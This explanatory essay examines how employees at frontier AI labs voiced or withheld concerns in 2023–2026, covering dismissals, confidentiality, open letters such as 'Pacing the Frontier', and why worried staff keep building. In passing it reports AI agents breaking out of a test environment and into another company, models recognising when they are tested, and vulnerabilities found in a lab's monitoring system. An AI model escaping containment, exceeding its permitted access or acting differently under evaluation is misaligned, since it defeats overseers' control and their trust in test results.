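Korbak and colleagues wrote that raising concerns and disagreeing openly had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week they lost their jobs. They had little reason to flatter a company that had just dismissed them, so their account deserves some weight. But they did have a reason to describe the old norms as permissive, because their defence depends on it. They note in the letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier in July, which suggests that open disagreement was common.

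The researchers' claim that colleagues were now afraid is weaker evidence, because the three no longer worked at OpenAI and must have relied on what friends told them. NPR quotes Wang's warning that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". This is an angry former employee's prediction, but it is plausible. Nobody would explain exactly what the three had done, so colleagues could become more careful even without accepting the researchers' story.

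The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR among its new embedded assessors. This shows that OpenAI remained willing to let some outsiders in, but not whether ordinary employees felt as free to message them as they had in August.

### What confidentiality protects

Labs have good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor that learned how OpenAI designed Astra could save months of work, and under American law a company can lose trade-secret protection if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Researchers also change employers often. Gizmodo relays an unproven allegation by sources close to the start-up Thinking Machines that its chief technology officer shared confidential information with rivals. About an hour after the start-up confirmed his departure, OpenAI announced that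 it was hiring him.

Spying is also a serious concern. A few weeks before details of the October dismissals became public, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. Aschenbrenner himself had argued that the company was too easy to steal from. People who believe AI could be as dangerous as a weapon should want labs to protect their models and methods, even though the necessary rules will sometimes hinder safety researchers.

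Some secrets protect the public directly. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026, and METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. Publishing exact instructions for evading the monitor before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. But secrecy also left outsiders relying on OpenAI's word. EconoTimes notes that the company said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its current system, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

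A company doesn't need a lifelong ban on criticism to protect a model's design. A narrower agreement could cover technical secrets and leave former employees free to call the company reckless. Cases are harder when the same information is both a trade secret and a reason for alarm. Astra's design was valuable to competitors, and it also made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. An employee could hardly explain that danger to an outside expert without revealing something about the design.

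### Why people say less under an unclear rule

Suppose a lab's employees could score everything they might tell an outside evaluator on a sensitivity scale from 0 to 100, and a strict rule forbids sharing anything above 60. Everyone knows the rule, so people talk freely about everything up to 60 and nothing above it.

Now suppose managers are more lenient and intend to fire people only for disclosures above 80, but never say so. Employees think the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100. An employee who would lose $1 million by being fired, and who values a useful conversation at $50,000, will accept at most a 5 percent chance of crossing the limit. The range spans 60 points, and 5 percent of 60 is 3, so she stops at 43. She therefore stays silent on more subjects than she would have under the strict managers.

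The size of the penalty also matters much more under the unclear rule. If crossing the limit would cost her only $100,000, she would accept a 50 percent chance of crossing it and talk about anything up to 70. Under the strict rule she would stop at 60 with either penalty. A lab that pays staff in very valuable equity and dismisses people without explanation therefore has particular reason to state its rules clearly.

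Real employees aren't all equally cautious. Someone who cares more about safety than money will keep talking well past 43, and so will someone who wrongly believes the managers are on their side. These people are the most likely to cross the hidden limit. When the company fires one of them without saying what they did, everyone else has reason to think the limit is lower than they had thought.

A lab can't write a precise rule for every situation. OpenAI had never investigated its own agents for breaking into another company, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the policies were changing as they worked. A detailed rule written in advance might have forbidden conversations with METR that turned out to be essential. But OpenAI could have named someone to decide within a day whether to approve a doubtful disclosure, and kept a written record of the answer. The researchers asked OpenAI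 to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that employees wouldn't have to guess what was allowed.

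## Open letters and what employees learn about one another

An employee who has to guess what her managers will tolerate usually has to guess what her colleagues think too. She may believe the company is moving too fast, notice that nobody at lunch says so, and conclude that she is alone. If most people at the table are thinking the same thing, they are in pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks few others do. Unlike people in an informational cascade, who set aside their own evidence, they trust their own judgment but misread everyone else's.

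The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported in 1993 that Princeton students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Over a semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined. A mistaken idea of what colleagues believe can therefore change a person's own beliefs.

A public list of names corrects employees' mistaken guesses about their colleagues' views by showing how many people agree, and who they are. It also creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If a company privately emailed each employee the results of a staff survey, they would all learn the numbers, but nobody could be sure that anyone else had read them. Common knowledge matters for actions that are only worth taking if others join in, such as refusing to work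 on a model.

Nobody has published a study that asks lab employees to guess their colleagues' views, so pluralistic ignorance in the labs is plausible but unproven. A lab could test for it by asking employees whether the company is going too fast and what share of their colleagues would say yes.

### One threshold in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains how two groups with almost the same opinions can behave completely differently. Its main example is a riot, but the model works just as well for a petition. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must sign before they will.

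Suppose a lab has 100 employees, and each will sign an open letter only after a certain number of colleagues have signed. This threshold is different for each employee and runs from 0 to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. The employee with threshold 1 sees that name and signs, which is enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until the most cautious employee signs after the other 99.

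Now suppose the employee with threshold 1 has just bought a house and wants to see two names before signing. The employee with threshold 0 still signs, but two employees are now waiting for a second name and everyone else is waiting for more. The petition stops at one signature instead of reaching 100, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would report a revolt at the first company but only one dissenter at the second.

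An organiser could rescue the second petition by privately persuading one more person to sign before publishing it. The list would then open with two names, and all 100 employees would end up signing. A chief executive's signature could have the same effect. If it made everyone slightly less cautious, lowering each threshold by one, everybody would sign without having changed their mind about AI.

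The example is deliberately fragile, because exactly one person has each threshold. In a large company, several people would share most thresholds, so losing one person would rarely matter. Real employees also care who has signed. An engineer might ignore fifty strangers and follow her own manager.

The economist Timur Kuran added that people hide their opinions, so nobody can see how close a group is to tipping. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. Citizens who disliked their governments had praised them in public for years. Once the governments fell, people who had been fairly content with them had a reason to claim they had always been opposed. Similarly, the first people to sign an unpopular open letter are probably sincere,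 but the seven-hundredth person to sign a popular one may just not want to be missing from the list.

### The letter that brought Altman back

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so its duty was to the mission, not to investors. Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him.

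On Monday the staff published a letter calling the directors incompetent to oversee the company. The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Greg Brockman came back. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts OpenAI's headcount that year at 770, and more than 700 people signed, which is over 90 percent of the staff. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

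Helen Toner, one of the directors, explained the decision on a podcast the following May. She said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The staff had heard none of this when they signed, and were choosing between a chief executive they knew and four directors who had explained almost nothing.

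Loyalty to Altman was probably part of the reason. Dozens of employees spent the weekend posting that OpenAI was nothing without its people. But employees also had a financial motive. They were about to be allowed to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that a company run Altman's way would make their equity worth millions, and concludes that the vast majority preferred working at a more traditional start-up.

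The evidence for peer pressure is weaker. In December 2023 Business Insider quoted one anonymous current employee, who said that many colleagues had felt pressured to sign. By this person's account, long-serving staff with the most equity had drafted the letter and phoned others late on Sunday night, and nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. Toner also said later that some employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, but she had just lost a dispute with him.

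These explanations are very hard to separate because so many employees signed. If only half had, one could ask whether the signers had more equity or had worked with Altman for longer, but nine in ten signed, so the list includes almost every kind of employee. Pasricha's figures do show that OpenAI had only 375 employees in February 2023, so more than half of those who faced the choice had been there for under a year. They had little time to become devoted to Altman or to learn how the board worked, which makes it more likely that many of them followed colleagues.

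By Monday evening, the few dozen people who had not signed stood out. An employee who thought the board might have a point would have seen more than 700 colleagues apparently disagree, though some of them may have had the same doubts. A list of names can therefore create pluralistic ignorance as well as end it. This was uncomfortable for anyone at OpenAI who worried about risk, because the directors who lost their seats included those most concerned with safety.

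### Thirteen names

Platformer reports that in June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented the people who knew most about the risks from telling the public. OpenAI had just begun to drop its exit agreements. The signers wanted labs to stop banning risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

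The Hill notes that six of the thirteen signers were anonymous. The letter's own list shows that all four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, and that the only current lab employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other named signers had already left the companies they were criticising.

An OpenAI engineer who read the letter and agreed with it learned that at least four colleagues did too, but not who they were. This was some comfort, but it didn't give her a visible ally in meetings, which Asch's experiments suggest is what helps people most. The signers also said little about particular launches. Platformer complained that such letters are opaque, and pointed out that Microsoft denied the only specific allegation Daniel Kokotajlo made in the *New York Times* that day, that it had tested a version of GPT-4 improperly. The signers answered that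 they had promised not to say more.

OpenAI said that it welcomed debate, and it set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. It did not endorse the letter.

### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, hundreds of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment. The signers said that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

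Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Notebookcheck also names as signatories Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

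| | OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The board's resignation and Altman's return | Freedom to criticise labs and report risks | Tools for slowing AI research later |
| Addressed to | OpenAI's directors | Frontier labs | The US government |
| Organisers | Long-serving staff, by one employee's account | Kokotajlo and others | Two nonprofits helped |
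| Signatures | More than 700, out of about 770 staff | 13, mostly former staff | 1,134 on the first day |
| Anonymous | None reported | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Lab leaders | Senior executives signed | No endorsement from OpenAI | Many signed; Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

Executives signed the two letters that attracted hundreds of employees. The signers of the small letter were criticising their own employers, which is harder than saying that AI is dangerous. Three letters are too few to separate these explanations, and the companies were also much larger by 2026.

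At least three people signed both of the later letters. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI before signing *A Right to Warn*, worked at Anthropic by 2026, and Nanda was still at Google. In Granovetter's terms, these three have very low thresholds. Most of the other signers had said nothing in public two years earlier, or had not yet joined a lab.

### Checking the count

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatures and comments made on the first day, lists 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, for a total of 1,134. Of these, 1,116 worked at the four largest employers, and the other 18 worked at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines or at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

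A few of the named signatories gave only a first name, and a well-known OpenAI employee is listed under his online pseudonym, Roon. He said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

Headcounts are a bigger problem than signature counts. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided that evening's slightly higher signature totals by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind.

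His figure for Anthropic is about right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the headcount at the end of September, taken from the company's stock market filing. Anthropic was growing fast, so it probably had fewer people in July, and the true share was probably 10 percent or a little more.

The OpenAI figure looks too low. LinkedIn listed 10,473 people there, but Tetley (2026) reported about 4,500 employees in March and a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI hired at a steady pace, it had roughly 6,100 employees in late July, and about 5.4 percent of them signed on the first day. Anthropic's rate would then be about twice OpenAI's, compared with three times using Trask's numbers.

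| | Signers on the first day | Anonymous signers | Estimated staff | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 5,300 to 5,600 | About 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 4,500 to 10,500 | 3% to 7% |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 10,200 at DeepMind, by LinkedIn | Under 2% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | Tens of thousands | Far below 1% |

The shares for Google and Meta mean very little. Google's signers include people from its cloud and hardware businesses, so it would be wrong to divide by DeepMind's headcount, and dividing by the whole company's would give a small fraction of 1 percent. Meta's signers include a content producer and a network engineer. Most employees of either company don't work on frontier models and may never have heard of the petition.

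Even the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to interpret. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, so it would probably have had more signers even if nobody there influenced anyone. Its chief executive had also signed, and in June the company had called for a way to pause. Mowshowitz thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4 percent of the biggest names signed. If so, a company where the organisers had more friends would have a higher rate. Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was the one lab conspicuously missing, which could mean that nobody there agreed, nobody dared to sign, or nobody was asked.

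### What the missing names suggest

About 90 percent of Anthropic's staff did not sign a mild request that their chief executive had signed and their company endorsed. Some had probably not seen it, and plenty of people never sign petitions. But if Anthropic had put heavy pressure on employees, far more of them should have signed. At OpenAI in 2023, nine in ten employees quickly signed a letter when colleagues were phoning round at night and everyone's savings were at stake. The July figures seem more consistent with employees being free to ignore a petition.

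The count also rose slowly after the first day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 signatures on 2 August, so 86 percent of them were already there on 28 July. If publication had shown hundreds of nervous employees that they were not alone, more of them would probably have signed that week, when the petition was in the news and two companies had just approved of it. Perhaps they already knew. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* mentions that Bloomberg had reported the letter was circulating, so the chain reaction in Granovetter's model may have happened in private messages before outsiders could see any names. The order of signing would show whether it did, but the website lists famous people first and nearly all the anonymous signers last.

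### Who hid their names

Google's signers were the most likely to stay anonymous, at 35 percent, compared with 21 percent of all other signers. If Google's signers were no more likely than the others to stay anonymous, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. So anonymity varies by company, but it doesn't follow the leaders' positions in any simple way.

Anthropic had a higher share of anonymous signers than OpenAI, and Meta's share was about the same as OpenAI's. If employees hid their names mainly because they feared their bosses, Anthropic should have had the lowest share and Meta the highest, since Mark Zuckerberg complained about doom on the day of publication. Google's share fits that explanation a little better. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) includes approving statements from OpenAI and Anthropic,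 and reports that Google had not replied and Meta declined to comment.

But the figures cover only people who signed. Frightened Meta employees could have chosen not to sign, which would leave a small group of confident signers, many of them in safety or security jobs. At Anthropic, where signing was more common, the signers may have included more cautious employees who would sign only anonymously. A low share of anonymous signers could therefore mean that a company is tolerant, or that it is intolerant and cautious employees didn't sign at all. Some signers may also have withheld their names because they worried about strangers online or future employers.

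### Conviction, permission or conformity

The list of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't show why each person signed. One may have believed every word, another may have believed it for years and signed because the executives' names showed that it was safe, and another may have had no strong opinion and joined because their team had.

Only 70 people left public comments, but these show that signers agreed on much less than the total number of signatures suggests. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace of development was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought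 good outcomes were the most likely.

Some comments sound too specific to be mere conformity. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of the work every month and that this had greatly increased his team's rate of progress. Swante Scholz of Google criticized his employer under his own name, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". But people who write comments are probably the most convinced, so their views can't be taken to represent those of the other 1,064.

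Signers' later actions are better evidence, at least for a few of them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a September post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called an all-out race "absurd" for anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later, his fellow signer Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. David Robinson signed and then resigned from OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni also signed, and they had spent months on the kind of work the petition calls for when OpenAI dismissed them.

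Employees did have permission to sign, but giving it required little of their companies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition only after it went live, Notebookcheck reports, so many people signed before they knew their company's official position. They could see that their bosses were interested, though, and Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Neither company had to change its plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. Critics quoted by The Next Web suspected that big labs want rules that keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web describes that motive as unproven, and it would explain an executive's signature better than a junior engineer's.

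### What the mild wording leaves hidden

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause and found it too soft. He thought "emerging risks" would make the public think of hacking when many signers meant human extinction, and he suspected that companies' communications teams had fought over the wording. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and said this was deliberate. Signers did not have to endorse any particular view of the danger or say that the time to act had come. He thought the organisers had found the strongest text that so many important people would sign.

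That was a sensible trade for anyone trying to influence Washington, but it means each signature reveals less about the signer. An employee who reads the list learns that at least 1,134 people would like the option of slowing down, but not how many of them think AI is likely to kill her.

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people in the various labs, and in China and America, can see that the others also want to slow down. Several chief executives had already expressed the general worry openly. But before the statement, a researcher at Anthropic could not have named 51 people at Meta who shared it, or known that Meta's chief scientist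 was one of them. The statement probably taught employees more about rival companies than about their own.

Employees learned almost nothing from the letter about which of their colleagues want to stop now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that he had talked to many signers and "they don't want a pause". However, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in his comment that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. An OpenAI employee who wants the company to halt its next training run can read all 330 of her colleagues' entries and still not know whether five or two hundred of them agree with her.

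## Why employees who fear the technology keep building it

More than 1,300 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in the summer of 2026, and most of them went on building the systems they had warned about. Some think those systems could kill everyone. There are serious arguments for staying, although outsiders often conclude that these employees don't really mean what they say or that money has corrupted them. It is hard to tell whether someone stays because of an argument or adopted it later as an excuse.

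### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, all but four months of it at OpenAI. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry, The Next Web reports. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that executives who sounded sensible in the press had expressed fear to him in private.

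According to Nolan, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone to build such systems. He wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

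The next day he gave an interview, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. Coxon was therefore objecting to a line of reasoning and where it would lead. Four months is a short time to judge a company, but his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing because he gave up his Anthropic stock.

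Evan Hubinger replied, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He kept his job after writing this. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

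Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published that Saturday, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that escaped from OpenAI, could take over the entire internet. He wanted to slow the growth of capabilities, but pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but limits on the rate of progress would have to wait for coordination with other companies and help from governments.

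On 13 September Amodei repeated on television, "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the technology blogger paddo, quotes him as telling CNN the same day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Both men wanted slower development, so paddo overstates the difference between them in saying that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite. They disagreed about whether a private company should keep building while it waits for everyone else to agree.

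### A less careful rival

The argument Coxon rejected starts from the premise that somebody will build very powerful AI soon. If so, the world is better off when the most careful developer is ahead, because that developer can use its lead to work on safety and set an example.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careless lab leads and 20 percent if a careful one does. The risk is then 30 percent if the careful lab stays out and 25 percent if it joins with an even chance of leading. But adding a strong competitor may make every lab hurry. If that adds 6 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 31 percent, slightly worse than if the careful lab had stayed out.

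The industry's history gives some reason to worry about those extra points, because each attempt to keep AI out of the wrong hands created another competitor. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, Sam Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and suggested that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. OpenAI followed, then Anthropic, whose founders no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, and then Musk's xAI.

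The argument also assumes that employees can tell which lab is the careful one. People at several labs believe it is theirs, and at most one group is right. A careful lab that took the lead and then didn't use that lead would be evidence against the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the race Amodei warns about. He also argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable to build.

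In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company pressures others to copy its safety practices. He says he never used the phrase to mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that the approach works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

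### Research, influence and cures

Safety researchers have another reason to stay if the dangers they study appear only in the most capable models. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because there was not much to study. He compares alignment work on the models of that time to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, researchers need access to frontier models, but they could learn a great deal from the existing ones without anyone training the next. Outside evaluators also work inside the labs, which may weaken the case for taking a job there. The argument for staying would be weak if most of the useful findings came from older models or from outsiders, and much stronger if researchers kept finding dangers in each new model that nobody could have found in the last one.

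An employee may also stay to influence decisions. This reason holds only if managers sometimes change a plan because of what she says, and her replacement would say less. She could check by listing the decisions she has changed in the past year. Staying would be harder to justify if her objections were repeatedly overruled or if she had stopped objecting. Coxon's case complicates this argument. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and few junior researchers will ever have that much influence in a meeting. But paddo thinks the posts spread so far because senior people who had stayed confirmed them. If so, Coxon's reach depended on Hubinger and Marks still being at the company.

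The remaining argument is that AI could do enormous good. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. By this reasoning, people would die because of a delay, just as they would in a catastrophe.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths and that only people alive today matter. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent, and thinks a delay would halve it, should accept a delay of more than six years. AI won't prevent every death, and most people care at least somewhat about future generations, so the acceptable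 delay would be even longer. The benefits therefore justify hurrying only for someone who thinks the danger is small, or that extra time would hardly reduce it. Amodei thinks that a year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The case for building quickly would also weaken if existing models could find most of the cures.

### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had spoken off the record, for about an hour each, with researchers from the frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Most said they had no idea, because they didn't think many jobs would be left. She then asked why they were building the technology, and whether that felt "dissonant".

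Sun often heard the hope that a world without disease would justify the disruption. She was more troubled by another common argument, that somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway. A researcher at Anthropic might be very worried but think that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic stopped. The researcher could then easily conclude that they could at least make the product safer, and might as well get some of the money too. Sun said that if she shared these researchers' beliefs, she probably wouldn't build it.

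She did not say how many people she had interviewed, and her social circle is not a random sample. Nobody else can check what they told her. Speaking off the record protected them from their employers, but they could still have wanted to look decent in front of a friend. Their admissions about money are therefore more credible than their hopes of curing disease, though most of them may well have meant both.

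Sun's account also suggests that employees have several reasons for staying at once. Someone with four reasons can lose any one of them without reconsidering. Asking which reason, if it turned out to be false, would make them leave might be better than asking why they stay.

### Careful employees, careless company

A company can take risks that nearly all its employees would refuse. Suppose a lab can launch a model now, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, or wait, with a 5 percent chance of going bankrupt. The shareholders lose everything in either disaster, so launching is five times safer on purely financial grounds. Almost any employee would choose to wait, since she can find another job after a bankruptcy.

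An employee who would prefer that the lab not launch a model may still be unable to prevent it. The lab can hire people who expect the launch to go well, and pay those with doubts enough that they put off deciding what to do. It can also divide the work so that few people see the whole risk. If one engineer refuses to take part, the lab replaces her and loses a few weeks. Employees could stop the launch if they all refused together, but each would have to know that the others were willing. Nobody needs to plan any of this, because most of it is ordinary company practice.

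One reply is that there may be no suppressed majority of worried employees. Most people at any company think about their pay, their families and whether they like their colleagues, and an engineer at a delivery firm doesn't need a theory about the future of drones. When a lab doubles in size every year or so, many of the new staff will see working there as a good job and bring habits from their last employer. On this view, employees don't try to settle deep disagreements with their coworkers, but nobody is enforcing a taboo.

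Other employees may agree with the launch. If they think bankruptcy would hand their lab's influence to a worse company, the lab isn't overriding their wishes. Marks's remark about seniority also counts against the idea that worried staff are working for reckless bosses. If the most senior people are the most afraid, then the people with the most power to slow down are choosing not to, and better coordination among junior engineers would not be enough to change that.

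The financial example is also too simple for these companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But this doesn't ensure that they will put safety first when competitors are close behind.

### Reasoning or rationalization

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts clash. "This technology might kill everyone" and "I build it for a living" clash in this way. A person can relieve the discomfort by quitting, by deciding that the danger is small, or by adding a thought that reconciles the two, such as "someone worse would build it".

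Two years later, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. When an interviewer later asked what they really thought, the students who got $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger thought that $20 was reason enough to lie, while students who had lied for $1 felt better if they believed what they had said.

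On this theory, an idealist who could earn as much elsewhere has more need to justify working at a lab than a researcher who admits to being there for the money. The evidence for the theory is mixed. In a replication of a related experiment in 39 laboratories, published in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues found that students who freely agreed to write an essay against their own opinion changed their attitudes no more than students who had no choice, contrary to the theory. But students who wrote such an essay did change their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral one.

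Outsiders can also diagnose dissonance too easily. Hubinger has not played down the danger, though the theory might lead one to expect him to. He may have relieved his discomfort with the thought that Anthropic is trying its best, or he may feel none because he has concluded that his work lowers the risk. Janis listed "collective rationalization" among the symptoms of groupthink, but a group can also share an argument because it is right.

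A practical test is to ask whether people said in advance what would make them stop, and what they did when it happened. The condition has to be something others can observe. Coxon said that models knowing when they are being tested used to be science fiction and was now "just a daily fact" of the work. A researcher could get used to that, but one who had written in 2022 that they would stop at this point would have had to stop or explain why they hadn't.

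The companies' records on this test are mixed:

- OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still fierce competitors, though OpenAI could argue that nobody is close enough.
- Anthropic's 2023 policy said it would pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, and co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.
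- OpenAI had defined a critical threshold for hacking ability before one of its models reached it in August 2026, and it then slowed work on that model. This is the clearest pass. But Nolan reports that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

The pauses that followed the summer's break-ins are harder to judge because reports differ on what the labs stopped. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, while Huamani writes that they paused some evaluations.

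A company can drop a condition without rationalizing, for example if it learns that its original rule was badly designed. But the new reason should be something it didn't know when it made the promise, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

In November 2026, Amodei offered a new condition for stopping. He said he believed AI could be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The commitment is real in principle, but the condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company can tell when it has been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

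### Stopping alone

Anthropic accepts alarming estimates of the danger far more readily than the idea that it should stop unilaterally. In June 2026, Amodei told Good Morning America that a pause would work only if all the labs and countries agreed to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays the company's view that one lab stopping "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. By November, Amodei had gone beyond objecting to a unilateral pause and was calling any pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

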